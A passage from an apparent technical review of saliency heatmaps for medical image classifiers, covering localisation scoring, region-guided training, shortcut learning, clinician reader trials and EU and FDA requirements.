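A heatmap can also fall inside the annotated region when the classifier is using a cue other than the disease, because that cue may be inside the region too. Part of a chest drain can lie within the outline of a pneumothorax, and a box around a mole can include a doctor's ink marks. Heat on the drain or the ink then counts as correct. Region replacement doesn't reveal this error, as with the size of the optic disc.

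A heatmap can also highlight plausible anatomy for other reasons. *Explainable and CPU-Efficient Brain Tumor Classification from MRI Using Two-Phase EfficientNetB3 Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows one Grad-CAM map per class, each for a correct prediction. The pituitary map highlights the hollow in the skull that holds the gland. The paper concludes that the maps "confirm the model has learned clinically meaningful, anatomically grounded representations". But a network that recognised only the level of the slice could highlight the same hollow, because the hollow is one of the most distinctive structures at that level.

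The map for a scan without a tumour is diffuse, and the paper counts this as correct too. *Comparative Study of Deep Learning Architectures for Brain Tumour Classification* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a different network, taking compact heat as a sign of a tumour and diffuse heat as a sign of its absence. Such readings are hard to disprove, particularly with a few selected examples. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI* scored maps from several networks against expert outlines. The highest hit rate was 25.5%, and many combinations of network and method were below 10%.

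Chapagai and colleagues tested whether plausible heatmaps accompany correct predictions on chest X-rays. Their DenseNet-121's heatmaps concentrated on the chest for both correct and false alarms, with median enrichments between 1.55 and 1.67 at three sites. At the hospital that supplied the training data, enrichment separated correct alarms from false ones with an AUROC of 0.484, slightly worse than chance. They explain that a confident false alarm also comes from strong evidence for the finding, which lies in the chest too. Some of the "false" alarms may have been right, since software had extracted that hospital's labels from reports.

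### Can localisation test faithfulness?

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* argues that scoring a heatmap against an annotated outline can't show whether the map is faithful to the classifier. A faithful map has to depend on the classifier, because different classifiers can use different parts of the same image. The outline depends only on the image and the label, so it stays the same whichever classifier produced the map. The score therefore measures how well the map matches where people expect the evidence to be. The textbook calls this confirmation bias.

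In the hospital example, classifier A uses the lesion and classifier B uses the metal marker. A perfectly faithful method highlights the lesion for A and the marker for B, so its average hit rate is 50%. A method that always highlights the lesion gets 100%. The second method therefore scores higher on localisation, although its map for B is wrong. In a milder case, Qiu's PACE map localised better than the standard maps but matched the chest X-ray classifier less well.

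The best reply is that the objection applies to outlines drawn by people, and researchers can instead set which region the classifier can use. They can do this through the data, as Arras and colleagues did with generated scenes in which only certain shapes determine the answer, or through the network's connections, as in DiFull and the blocked VGG-16. The region then describes what the classifier can use, so heat outside it counts against the map.

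This reply seems right to me only for claims about heat outside the region.

The connections give a firmer guarantee than the design of the data, since a disconnected pixel can never affect the score. Designing the data ensures that an accurate classifier needs the region, but the classifier may still respond to things outside it, as with the two dogs.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* describes an experiment in which researchers wrote the class name on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and varied how often the caption was wrong. The textbook expects a network to rely on the captions when they are always right. But the pictured object predicts the label equally well in that case, so the design alone doesn't show which one the network uses. To find out, researchers would have to change the caption and record the effect on the output.

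Ordinary medical scans don't guarantee that only the annotated region predicts the label, or that an accurate classifier uses that region. Researchers could come closer to guaranteeing both by adding artificial lesions to a random half of a set of healthy scans and training a classifier to detect them. Apart from traces of the editing, nothing else in the scans would then predict the label, so an accurate classifier would have to use the altered area. A heatmap that missed this area would be wrong, at least for that network and lesions of that size.

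## Whether training on annotated regions makes classifiers more reliable

Researchers can train a classifier with a penalty for using anything outside the annotated region. If classifiers fail on new data because they use the wrong part of the image, this training should make them fail less often. In experiments it sometimes does, but the methods that improve accuracy most are often not the ones that improve localisation most.

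### Three kinds of penalty

All three methods add a term, weighted by a constant $\lambda$, to the usual classification loss $L_{\text{class}}$. Let $m$ be a mask that is 1 inside the annotated region and 0 outside.

A gradient penalty discourages the output from reacting to small changes in outside pixels. In the version called GradMask,

$$L=L_{\text{class}}+\lambda\,\Big\lVert(1-m)\odot\frac{\partial\,|\hat y_0-\hat y_1|}{\partial x}\Big\rVert_2,$$

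where $\hat y_0$ and $\hat y_1$ are the raw outputs for the two classes and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. If only two outside pixels affect the output, with gradients of 3 and 4, the penalty is $5\lambda$. An older version, "right for the right reasons" (RRR), uses the squared gradient of the summed log probabilities.

A gradient describes only how the output responds to very small changes in the input. Suppose the output jumps when a corner marker is about half visible and is flat otherwise. The gradient is then zero on every scan with a full marker or none, so the gradient penalty is also zero, yet removing the marker changes the output completely. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) demonstrates this problem on a two-dimensional example and argues that gradient penalties work only if the network's output is smooth enough, which may reduce accuracy.

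Activation matching, or ActDiff, compares the network's internal values $o$ for the original image and for a copy with a scrambled background:

$$L=L_{\text{class}}+\lambda\,\lVert o(x_{\text{masked}})-o(x)\rVert_2.$$

Each copy of an image keeps the annotated region but has the pixels outside it shuffled into a new random order. If the classifier's internal values are the same for the original and the copy, its prediction can't depend on how the background is arranged. It can still depend on the background's overall brightness, which shuffling doesn't change.

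Box guidance rewards attribution mass inside a box. Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, turn relevance mass accuracy into a loss:

$$L=L_{\text{class}}-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_{p\in G}R_p}{\sum_p R_p}.$$

Since only the total inside the box counts, the network isn't pushed to highlight the background that a box usually includes.

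### Crosses with a planted shortcut

In *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) tested whether better localisation goes with better performance on new data. They trained a ResNet-18 ten times with each of GradMask, RRR and ActDiff. They also tried masked training, which trains the classifier on copies of the images with scrambled backgrounds, and an adversarial method. In the adversarial method, a second network is trained to detect from the classifier's internal values whether the background was scrambled, and the classifier is trained to prevent this. All the networks were tested on intact images.

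The first task was to distinguish images with one cross from images with two. Each of the 500 training images also had a small box in a bottom corner, on the left for one cross and on the right for two. The validation and test images had the box on the opposite side, so a network that relied on the box would have an AUROC of 0.

The ordinary network did that. Networks trained with ActDiff, the adversarial method or masked training all learned to use the crosses. Training with GradMask or RRR was unstable and never reached the best performance, but it stopped the networks from relying on the box. Across the training runs, IoU with the crosses and AUROC rose together, except in masked training, where the networks classified well but their maps still highlighted the box.

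### X-rays tied to a hospital or a view

The other two tasks used real X-rays. In one, the networks had to detect an enlarged heart in images from PadChest and ChestX-ray8, an earlier release of the US collection. In training, 90% of the positive cases came from PadChest, but in validation and testing 90% came from the US collection. The annotated region was a circle that left out the edges of the image, where the two collections differ visibly.

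In the other task, the networks had to detect pneumonia, and the shortcut was the direction of the X-ray beam. Most positive training images were taken with the beam in one direction, and most positive test images with it in the other. The annotated regions were boxes drawn by radiologists. Viviano and colleagues also made a version of each task without the induced correlation.

Each cell below gives AUROC and then IoU, computed from Integrated Gradients maps:

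| Training method | Heart, tied to hospital | Heart, not tied | Pneumonia, tied to view | Pneumonia, not tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70, 0.33 | 0.93, 0.42 | 0.20, 0.05 | 0.76, 0.10 |
| Masked | 0.77, 0.38 | 0.90, 0.39 | 0.56, 0.08 | 0.50, 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73, 0.58 | 0.63, 0.26 | 0.68, 0.02 | 0.60, 0.05 |
| Adversarial | 0.68, 0.32 | 0.92, 0.40 | 0.62, 0.05 | 0.65, 0.04 |
| GradMask | 0.74, 0.50 | 0.94, 0.48 | 0.49, 0.08 | 0.75, 0.11 |
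| RRR | 0.57, 0.33 | 0.93, 0.42 | 0.21, 0.05 | 0.75, 0.10 |

On the pneumonia task with the reversed correlation, ActDiff raised AUROC from 0.20 to 0.68 while IoU fell from 0.05 to 0.02. IoU also fell for maps made with plain gradients or occlusion. GradMask had a higher IoU than ActDiff, but its AUROC was 0.49, about the same as guessing.

These IoUs are very low. The researchers kept as many top-scoring pixels as the region contained, so an IoU of 0.05 means that the maps highlighted about 10% of the region. A random map would do equally well if the boxes covered 10% of the image. The pneumonia maps may therefore never have localised the disease. The fall from 0.05 to 0.02 matters less than the fact that IoU did not improve when AUROC rose so much.

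IoU and AUROC diverged less on the heart task. ActDiff and GradMask improved both, but ActDiff raised IoU by 0.25 and AUROC by only 0.03, less than the spread between training runs. Masked training had the highest AUROC, and its IoU rose or fell slightly depending on the attribution method.

Without the induced correlation, no method clearly improved AUROC, and some lowered it considerably. ActDiff's drop from 0.93 to 0.63 on the heart task was a tuning problem. When the researchers allowed much smaller values of $\lambda$, the selected value practically switched the penalty off, and AUROC returned to 0.93. Allowing smaller values didn't help on the pneumonia task.

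The same wider search casts doubt on what caused ActDiff's gain on pneumonia. With the correlation present, the selected $\lambda$ was about $10^{-12}$, and AUROC was 0.71, slightly higher than before. Viviano and colleagues suspect that the penalty has a strong effect even at tiny weights, but it's hard to see how a term multiplied by $10^{-12}$ could matter. The learning rate was also almost 600 times lower than the ordinary network's, which could explain the gain instead. The result still shows that performance on new data can improve without localisation, but it is weak evidence that matching activations caused the improvement.

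The gains also depended on the validation images. The researchers tuned the methods on images with the reversed correlation, which helped them choose networks that ignored the shortcut. They then repeated the experiment using validation images with the same correlation as the training images, and set $\lambda$ to 1. On pneumonia, ActDiff's test AUROC was 0.33, compared with 0.37 for ordinary training, and no method exceeded 0.43. On the heart task, some of the benefit remained: masked training scored 0.78 and GradMask 0.74, compared with 0.64 for ordinary training. The researchers therefore recommend taking validation images from a different setting, which doesn't require knowing what the shortcut is.

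The X-ray results probably differed from the cross results partly because the shortcuts in X-rays are spread across the image. In the cross images, the box in the corner lay entirely outside the mask. A hospital's equipment can affect contrast everywhere, and the direction of the beam changes the appearance of the whole chest. A network can therefore pick up either cue inside the annotated region, even when training penalises it for using pixels outside.

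Viviano and colleagues acknowledge that their methods can't remove misleading cues inside the mask. They used small medical datasets with large, artificial shifts between training and testing, and they call for tests in other settings before anyone concludes that localisation and generalisation are unrelated.

### Box guidance on photographs

The results of Rao and colleagues are more favourable. They trained networks to name all the objects in photographs from VOC 2007 and COCO, and measured accuracy with F1, which penalises both missed objects and false alarms. After guidance, one type of ResNet-50 put 7.2 percentage points more of its attribution mass inside the annotated boxes, and its F1 rose by 1.4 points. Using boxes on only 25 VOC images, 1% of the training set, raised the share of mass inside the boxes by up to 23 points, while F1 fell by 0.3.

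In most configurations, though, better localisation came with lower F1. The researchers point out that the test and training photographs have the same kinds of background, so a network that stops using context loses helpful information.

The case for guidance is stronger when the background misleads. In Waterbirds-100, every training picture shows a waterbird on water or a landbird on land, but half of each kind of bird appears on the other background in the test pictures. The researchers gave the networks boxes for 1% of the training pictures and, unlike Viviano and colleagues in their main experiments, chose the final networks using validation pictures with the same correlation as the training set. These are the test accuracies:

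| Network | Waterbirds on land | Landbirds on water | All pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos, ordinary | 43.4% | 37.2% | 68.7% |
| B-cos, guided | 56.1% | 40.4% | 71.2% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 53.7% | 39.6% | 70.8% |
| ResNet-50, guided at the last layer | 60.7% | 56.1% | 78.1% |
| ResNet-50, guided at the input pixels | 47.9% | 42.4% | 71.2% |

Guiding training with annotated regions raised overall accuracy for both ResNet-50 and B-cos, a network designed so that its attribution map follows directly from its computation. However, the guided B-cos network still misclassified most landbirds on water, and guiding ResNet-50 at the input pixels made it less accurate on waterbirds on land. The study shows only examples of how the heatmaps changed on these pictures, so it doesn't establish how closely the gains in accuracy followed the gains in localisation.

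Sauter, Miletić and colleagues (2024) found a similar improvement in a reproduction that keeps the original paper's title, *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*. Accuracy on waterbirds on land rose from 40.5% to 55.0% in a single run. They confirmed that better localisation usually comes with somewhat lower accuracy on ordinary photographs. They also found a correlation of 0.82 between the size of the boxes and the share of mass inside them, so the score partly reflects object size.

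### Does the choice of region matter?

Guidance may raise accuracy for reasons unrelated to the annotated regions, since any extra penalty might stop a network from fitting its training data too closely. *Visual Grounding Methods for VQA are Working for the Wrong Reasons!* (2020) tested this on networks that answer questions about pictures, using a dataset in which the usual answers differ between training and testing. Accuracy was 40.1% without guidance. One guidance method raised it to 48.2% with relevant regions marked by people and 48.0% with irrelevant regions. Another raised it to 49.1% and 49.2% respectively. Even random regions that changed throughout training improved accuracy.

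In the bird experiment, by contrast, the choice of region did matter. Rao and colleagues also guided networks towards the background and tested whether they could tell land from water. When a waterbird is pictured on land, a network's answer can match either the bird or the background. The ordinary B-cos network's answer matched the bird in 43.4% of these pictures. That share rose to 56.1% with guidance towards the bird and fell to 37.2% with guidance towards the background. A general effect of adding a penalty would not move the share in opposite directions.

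Several other studies report benefits but don't establish whether the annotated regions themselves caused them. *Divisive Decisions* (2025) reports gains with human-marked regions when networks must detect kinds of synthetic faces absent from training. *Learning To Focus* (2026) reports better classification on medical images, and more robustness to blur, noise and changes in brightness on chest X-rays. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) finds gains on photographs from unfamiliar collections, but warns that noisy attribution maps can sometimes strengthen a misleading correlation. Each comparison would need a control group of networks guided towards irrelevant regions to show that the gains came from the annotated ones.

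### A skin-lesion classifier with 96% pointing accuracy

In *Privileged Lesion-Context Relational Distillation for Mask-Free Skin Lesion Classification*, Rahi, Hossain and colleagues (2026) achieved some of the highest localisation scores in medical imaging. They first trained a "teacher" network on close-up photographs of skin, each paired with a copy showing only the lesion. A smaller "student" network, given only the photographs, then learned to reproduce the teacher's predictions, its attention maps and the relationships between its internal values for lesions and surrounding skin.

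On held-out images from HAM10000, a collection with seven types of skin lesion, the peak of the student's attention map fell on the lesion 96.4% of the time, and 95.6% of the attention was within the lesion. The same network trained without a teacher scored 88.5% and 72.0%. Training with the teacher also raised macro-F1, from 0.704 to 0.773 on HAM10000 and from 0.683 to 0.732 on another collection, ISIC 2018.

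Tests of versions with only some of these components suggest that concentrating on the lesion doesn't by itself explain the student's higher accuracy. Training the student directly to keep its attention on the lesion lowered macro-F1 to 0.691 on HAM10000 and 0.619 on ISIC 2018. Copying only the teacher's attention gave 0.676 and 0.643. On ISIC 2018, only the full method did better than the network without a teacher. Showing a network only the outlined lesion also lowered macro-F1 on HAM10000, to 0.669, so the surrounding skin seems to contain useful information.

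Rahi and colleagues didn't measure how covering the lesions, or the rulers and ink marks that can appear beside them, changed the predictions. They couldn't measure localisation on the new collection, ISIC 2018, because they had no outlines for it. They also didn't compare the maps with a fixed patch in the centre of the image, although these photographs usually centre on the lesion and a network without guidance already hit it 88.5% of the time.

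The student computes its attention map separately from its diagnosis, so training could move the attention onto the lesion without changing what the diagnosis depends on. The paper doesn't specify whether the scores are for this map or for the Grad-CAM++ maps in its illustrations.

### When localisation becomes the training target

A high localisation score is evidence that a classifier uses the annotated region only if classifiers that use it score highly more often than those that don't. Suppose that, after ordinary training, 80% of the classifiers that use the region score above some threshold, compared with 10% of the others. A score above the threshold then multiplies the odds that a classifier uses the region by 8. If training on the score itself raises these figures to 95% and 90%, the same result multiplies the odds by only 1.06. The training may have made more classifiers use the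 region, but the score can no longer show whether it did.

A network can satisfy box guidance while relying mainly on a shortcut. Take the hospital example, in which every training scan with a lesion also has a marker. Suppose a network adds 1 to its score for a lesion, subtracts 4 if the corner has no marker, and answers "lesion" if the total is above 0.5:

| Scan | Score | Answer | Positive mass on the lesion |
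|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion and marker | 1 | lesion | 100% |
| Neither | −4 | no lesion | no box to score |
| Lesion only | −3 | no lesion | 100% |

The network classifies every training scan correctly and has a perfect localisation score, but misses every lesion without a marker. The missing marker counts as evidence against a lesion, and Grad-CAM removes such evidence from the map. Scans without a lesion have no box, so guidance doesn't apply to them.

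In *Learning from the Right Regions*, Faruqui and Dubey (2026) trained networks to detect 14 findings on chest X-rays, with a penalty for strong Grad-CAM heat outside the boxes for each finding. In one convolutional network, the share of attribution mass inside the boxes rose from 14.0% to 62.5%, while F1 pooled over all findings barely changed, from 0.690 to 0.692. Even the weakest penalty they tried raised the share to 55.3%. Results for three transformers were similar, with large gains in localisation and small, mixed changes in accuracy. Faruqui and Dubey trained each version once and didn't test on another hospital's images.

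Faruqui and Dubey caution that they used Grad-CAM both to train the networks and to score them, so the gain doesn't show faithfulness. In one of their examples, heat fell on the blank border added to make the X-ray square. Even when training doesn't target localisation directly, it can improve localisation without improving faithfulness, as Akter and colleagues found with heatmap-consistency training on brain MRI.

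Scoring the network with a different attribution method from the one used in training is a partial safeguard. In the heart experiment, GradMask penalised gradients, but IoU also rose from 0.41 to 0.50 on occlusion maps, so the improvement wasn't limited to the kind of map used in training. Region replacement is a stronger check, and so is testing on images where the suspected shortcut no longer predicts the label.

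*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* also recommends training the classifier so that its output changes little when irrelevant pixels change. This directly limits the classifier's dependence on those pixels, instead of constraining a map of that dependence. The paper notes that the method has difficulties when there are many irrelevant features, as there are when most of an image lies outside the annotated region.

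## What the gap means for trust in safety-sensitive settings

Before deployment, a developer or hospital can audit a classifier by checking many heatmaps for signs that it relies on something it shouldn't. The audit only has to find a recurring pattern, which the auditors can then test by editing images. After deployment, a doctor can use the heatmap beside a single prediction to decide whether to believe that prediction. This heatmap has to be informative about the individual patient, because the doctor can't stop to test the classifier.

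### Heatmaps as warnings at three sites

Chapagai and colleagues tested whether heatmaps can warn of errors when a classifier moves to a new hospital. They trained a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer on ChestX-ray14, a dataset from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They then ran both networks on 25,554 X-rays from three sites: the NIH, Stanford Hospital, and a pair of hospitals in Hanoi. Each network decided whether up to 12 findings were present in each X-ray, which gave 303,768 decisions per network. Depending on the network and site, between 47% and 66% of the positive calls were wrong, so a way to spot the wrong ones would be useful.

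Grad-CAM's maps often missed the findings. On 520 findings in the Stanford X-rays that benchmark radiologists had also located, the map's peak fell inside the reference outline 57.5% of the time for the DenseNet and 38.1% for the transformer, compared with 88.8% for the radiologists. A doctor who rejected every detection whose map peaked outside the finding would reject almost a third of the DenseNet's correct detections at Stanford.

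New patients have no outlines, so the researchers scored each map by its enrichment over the whole chest. They compared this with the decision margin, which measures how far the network's score lies from the cut-off for a positive call. The first two columns of figures give the AUROC for ranking the DenseNet's correct positive calls above its wrong ones:

| Site | Enrichment | Decision margin | Change from adding enrichment |
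|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 | +0.002 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 | −0.009 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 | −0.023 |

The last column shows the effect of adding enrichment to an error detector that already used the margin and the change in the prediction after mirroring the X-ray. The researchers fitted the detector on half of the NIH test patients and applied it unchanged to the other half and to the new sites. For the transformer, adding enrichment raised AUROC by at most 0.005. The confidence intervals rule out a gain of more than 0.011 for either network at any site.

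The decision margin predicts errors only modestly well, but better than the heatmap does. In Hanoi, 56.6% of the DenseNet's positive calls were wrong. Keeping only the half with the largest margins lowered this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the highest enrichment lowered it to 50.3%. At NIH, selecting by enrichment slightly raised the share of wrong calls, from 63.6% to 64.8%.

Enrichment made the detector worse in Hanoi because the relationship between enrichment and correctness had reversed. At NIH, among calls with similar confidence, those with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong, so the fitted detector used concentration as a sign of error. In Hanoi, calls with more concentrated maps were more often correct. Two other attribution methods, LIME and SHAP, showed the same change for the DenseNet, so Grad-CAM alone can't explain it.

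Chapagai and colleagues think that much of the reversal came from a different mix of findings and errors. Suppose the network's maps are concentrated when it calls an enlarged heart and diffuse when it calls pleural thickening, and that half of its thickening calls are right at every hospital. If 30% of its heart calls are right at one hospital and 70% at another, concentrated maps are associated with errors at the first and with correct calls at the second. But at either hospital, a doctor who knows which finding the network has called learns nothing more from the map about whether the call is right.

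Labelled cases from the new hospital only partly helped. When the researchers refitted the detector on Hanoi data, enrichment still did not reliably improve results for positive calls. It did help to identify findings that the networks had missed, raising AUROC by up to 0.052 at Stanford. Missed findings tended to have concentrated maps because the network had found some evidence for them, but not enough to reach the cut-off.

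This study doesn't rule out that heatmaps could warn of some errors. Heat on the wrong lung counts as inside the chest, so enrichment can't detect an error that a radiologist might notice. The study also didn't test how doctors would use the maps.

The researchers did find a larger problem that heatmaps would be a poor way to manage. At Stanford, the DenseNet still ranked X-rays with oedema above others fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.83, but at the cut-off chosen on NIH data it detected only 0.8% of oedema cases, compared with 42.4% at NIH. They therefore recommend adjusting the cut-offs on local cases before anyone relies on the classifier.

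### Trials with human readers

A single number may not capture everything doctors get from a heatmap. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023) with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants used case descriptions and chest X-rays to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' breathing failure.

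Each participant first saw two cases without AI, which gave a baseline accuracy of 73.0%. They then saw three cases with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a systematically biased one. The researchers randomly chose 226 participants to see heatmaps as well. These are the changes from the baseline, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
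|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased model, participants who saw heatmaps did 2.3 points better than those who didn't, but the interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2. The result is therefore consistent with a useful benefit, but not with one large enough to cancel the harm.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that had learned to predict age, but whose output the researchers presented as the likelihood of pneumonia. Its heatmaps highlighted bone outside the lungs, which is a sensible place to look for signs of age but not of pneumonia. The maps may therefore have accurately shown what the model used, yet some participants still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it. Healthcare Dive, a trade news site,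 reports that nearly 67% of participants didn't know that models could be systematically biased, so training might improve these results.

Later evidence gives little reason to expect that heatmaps protect doctors from wrong predictions. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which people, nearly all of them clinicians, evaluated explanations. Trust rose in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it directly. Only six studies explicitly tested safety, for example by including wrong predictions, and only two of those found a benefit. Instead of relying on ordinary heatmaps, one of the two showed doctors similar cases and the other presented evidence for and against a diagnosis.

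In one of the more rigorous studies in the review, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRIs. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap, but the further gain from the heatmap was not statistically significant. In another, a classifier with Grad-CAM maps did not change the diagnoses of 45 emergency physicians who used it during routine work. Most of the studies were small, and the review rated about 60% of them as having a high risk of bias.

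Better attribution methods might not solve the problem. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists correct and incorrect suggestions about mammograms. Heatmaps didn't reduce reliance on the wrong suggestions, alone or with additional numerical information. Ud Din and colleagues report that the experiment covered 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions, and that people designed its explanations by hand. Faults in an attribution method therefore can't explain the result.

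*A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026), a smaller survey, asked 33 physicians and medical students to assess eight kinds of explanation. Participants made the most false diagnoses with heatmaps and rated them harder to understand than no explanation. But they saw each kind with only one correct and one incorrect AI diagnosis, so the heatmap cases may have been harder to diagnose.

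Experience partly protects radiologists from wrong AI suggestions, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with simulated AI suggestions. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The first ten suggestions were right, which gave readers a reason to trust the system. To work as a warning, a heatmap would have to overcome that trust.

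Some studies report that heatmaps help. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists read 912 images, first without Grad-CAM maps and then with them, and their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%. Because of this order, some of the gain may come from having a second look. The maps also localised the lesions unusually well, with a hit rate of 91%.

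A heatmap's usefulness may also depend on what other information is shown with it. *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* tested AI assistance for suspicious breast lesions. A heatmap together with the algorithm's stated certainty improved radiologists' accuracy by 2.8%, but a heatmap alone did not. The heat lay mostly along the border between the tumour and the surrounding tissue, which the radiologists initially found unintuitive because they concentrated on the lesion itself. Heat along the border may correctly describe the classifier, but a doctor could easily mistake it for a sign of error.

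### The case for heatmaps in an audit

Heatmaps have a better record at finding shortcuts that lie outside the intended evidence. They highlighted the source tag in the horse photographs and a chest tube in a false alarm for pneumothorax. In Jabbour and colleagues' trial, a developer who saw the bones highlighted in case after case would have had good reason to investigate, even though individual clinicians were still misled by the bad advice.

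An audit should use a random sample of images, because selected examples can hide a problem. If a shortcut shows up in a fifth of the maps, a random sample of 20 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them. If it shows up in only 1%, the auditors need about 300 maps for a 95% chance. They also have to recognise the shortcut, so it helps to sort the maps by hospital, scanner, treatment and type of error before looking.

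A classifier may rely on misleading cues even when its maps show nothing suspicious. Scanner noise can affect the whole image, a misleading cue can lie inside the annotated region, and Grad-CAM leaves out evidence against a class. Auditors therefore need other tests as well.

Chapagai and colleagues note that FUTURE-AI, an international consensus guideline for AI in healthcare, includes explainability among its six principles. Radiologists interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* considered heatmaps and confidence levels the most essential information for such a system to show. The guideline and the radiologists' preference are good reasons to provide explanations, but neither is evidence that a heatmap will reveal an error in a particular case.

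### What regulators ask for

The European Union's AI Act treats many AI medical devices as high-risk. In the text adopted in 2024, Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state how accurate the system is. Article 14 requires human oversight and mentions the tendency to rely too much on AI output. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness.

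Medical devices don't have to meet these requirements yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 moved the deadline for high-risk AI in regulated products, including medical devices, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The amendment also lets the European Commission limit the Act's requirements where sector-specific laws already contain similar ones, according to CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII*.

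The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees AI software for medical diagnosis. According to the University of Michigan's 2023 article, the FDA has issued guidance calling on developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible, so that clinicians can review its reasoning. In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, the FDA also recommends reporting performance in relevant patient subgroups.

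Under the three EU articles and the FDA's draft guidance, developers need not prove that a classifier depends on a particular region of the image. A developer who reports high accuracy and supplies heatmaps may therefore have addressed performance and transparency without showing what the classifier uses. Subgroup results come closer to showing this, provided the subgroups separate the disease from a likely shortcut.

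### Evidence for a claim that a classifier uses a region

A hospital or regulator that hears such a claim can ask for four kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Risk it addresses | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Localisation clearly above chance and a position control | The overlap comes only from the region's size or usual position | A map that misdescribes the classifier |
| Region replacement, compared with replacing similar regions elsewhere | The prediction doesn't need the region, whatever the map shows | A shortcut that the classifier uses as well |
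| A test with the region hidden | The classifier can give the same answer from the surroundings | Whether it uses the surroundings when the region is visible |
| Performance at a new site where the suspected shortcut no longer predicts the label | The classifier fails when the shortcut stops working | Shortcuts that nobody suspected and that still work there |

A classifier can pass the first two tests and still be unsafe. One example is the network that adds 1 to its score for a lesion, subtracts 4 if the metal marker is missing, and answers "lesion" above 0.5. It had a perfect localisation score on the training hospital's scans. Replacing the lesion lowers the score from 1 to 0 and changes the answer, so the prediction does depend on the annotated region.

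With the lesions hidden, scans from patients with lesions score 0 because they still have markers, while the other scans score −4. The AUROC is therefore 1 even though no lesion is visible, because the classifier can separate the two groups by the markers alone.

AUROC alone can also mislead when the network is tested at the new hospital. If that hospital doesn't use markers, lesion scans score −3 and the others −4, so the AUROC is again 1 even though the network detects no lesions at its existing cut-off. The evidence should include the share of cases detected at the cut-off the hospital will use. A lower cut-off would solve the problem at this hospital. At a hospital that puts markers on patients regardless of disease, no single cut-off would separate patients with lesions from those without, because a healthy patient with a marker scores 0 and a patient with a lesion but no marker scores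 −3.

Doctors everywhere treat pneumothorax with chest drains, so a classifier that relies on drains as a shortcut could still do well at many new hospitals. A better test than moving it to a new hospital would compare its results on untreated patients who have a pneumothorax with its results on patients who still have a drain after the lung has re-expanded. This requires someone to label drains separately from the disease.

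Such a test also requires enough cases. Chapagai and colleagues had 16 X-rays with pneumothorax from Stanford and 18 from Hanoi. If a classifier detects about 80% of 16 cases, the 95% margin of error is roughly 20 percentage points. With 100 cases, it is about 8 points. To measure performance on untreated patients that precisely, a hospital needs about 100 patients who have the disease and have not been treated for it.

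If these tests give conflicting results, the developer should make a narrower claim. A classifier that does well at the new site but fails region replacement may be a good predictor, and the developer can report that performance without claiming that the classifier uses the lesion.

### When other evidence is acceptable

A classifier can be useful without using the annotated region. Relying on effects of the disease outside the outline, such as swelling around a brain tumour, is acceptable if the classifier performs well on the patients it will be used on and nobody presents its output as a judgement about the outlined area alone.

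How much the location matters depends on how the prediction will be used. Software that decides which scans a radiologist reads first can use any reliable sign of urgent disease, as long as the radiologist then examines the whole image. If a surgeon will use the result to decide where to take a biopsy, the software has to identify the right place, so accuracy on image-level labels isn't enough.

A classifier can rely on cues that are reliable but appear too late to help. A patient with a chest drain has usually already been diagnosed, and a doctor has already found a mole with ink around it worrying. A classifier that uses such cues can score well on old records but add little for patients who have not yet been diagnosed.

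Doctors may also count the same evidence twice. Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of pneumonia before anyone considers age, and the patient's age doubles the odds, raising the chance to about 18%. If the doctor has already allowed for age and treats the output of an age-based classifier as independent evidence, the odds double again and the estimate rises to about 31%. The classifier's output is valid evidence, but the doctor has to know that it comes from age.

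Good performance against the labels is not enough if the labels are biased. In the University of Michigan's article, Jenna Wiens, one of the trial's researchers, gives the example of a dataset in which doctors have underdiagnosed heart failure in women. A classifier trained on it could learn that being female lowers the risk, and it would appear accurate at any hospital whose doctors make the same mistake. Finding this error requires comparing the classifier's predictions with a more reliable diagnosis, since neither a heatmap nor another set of routine labels would correct it.
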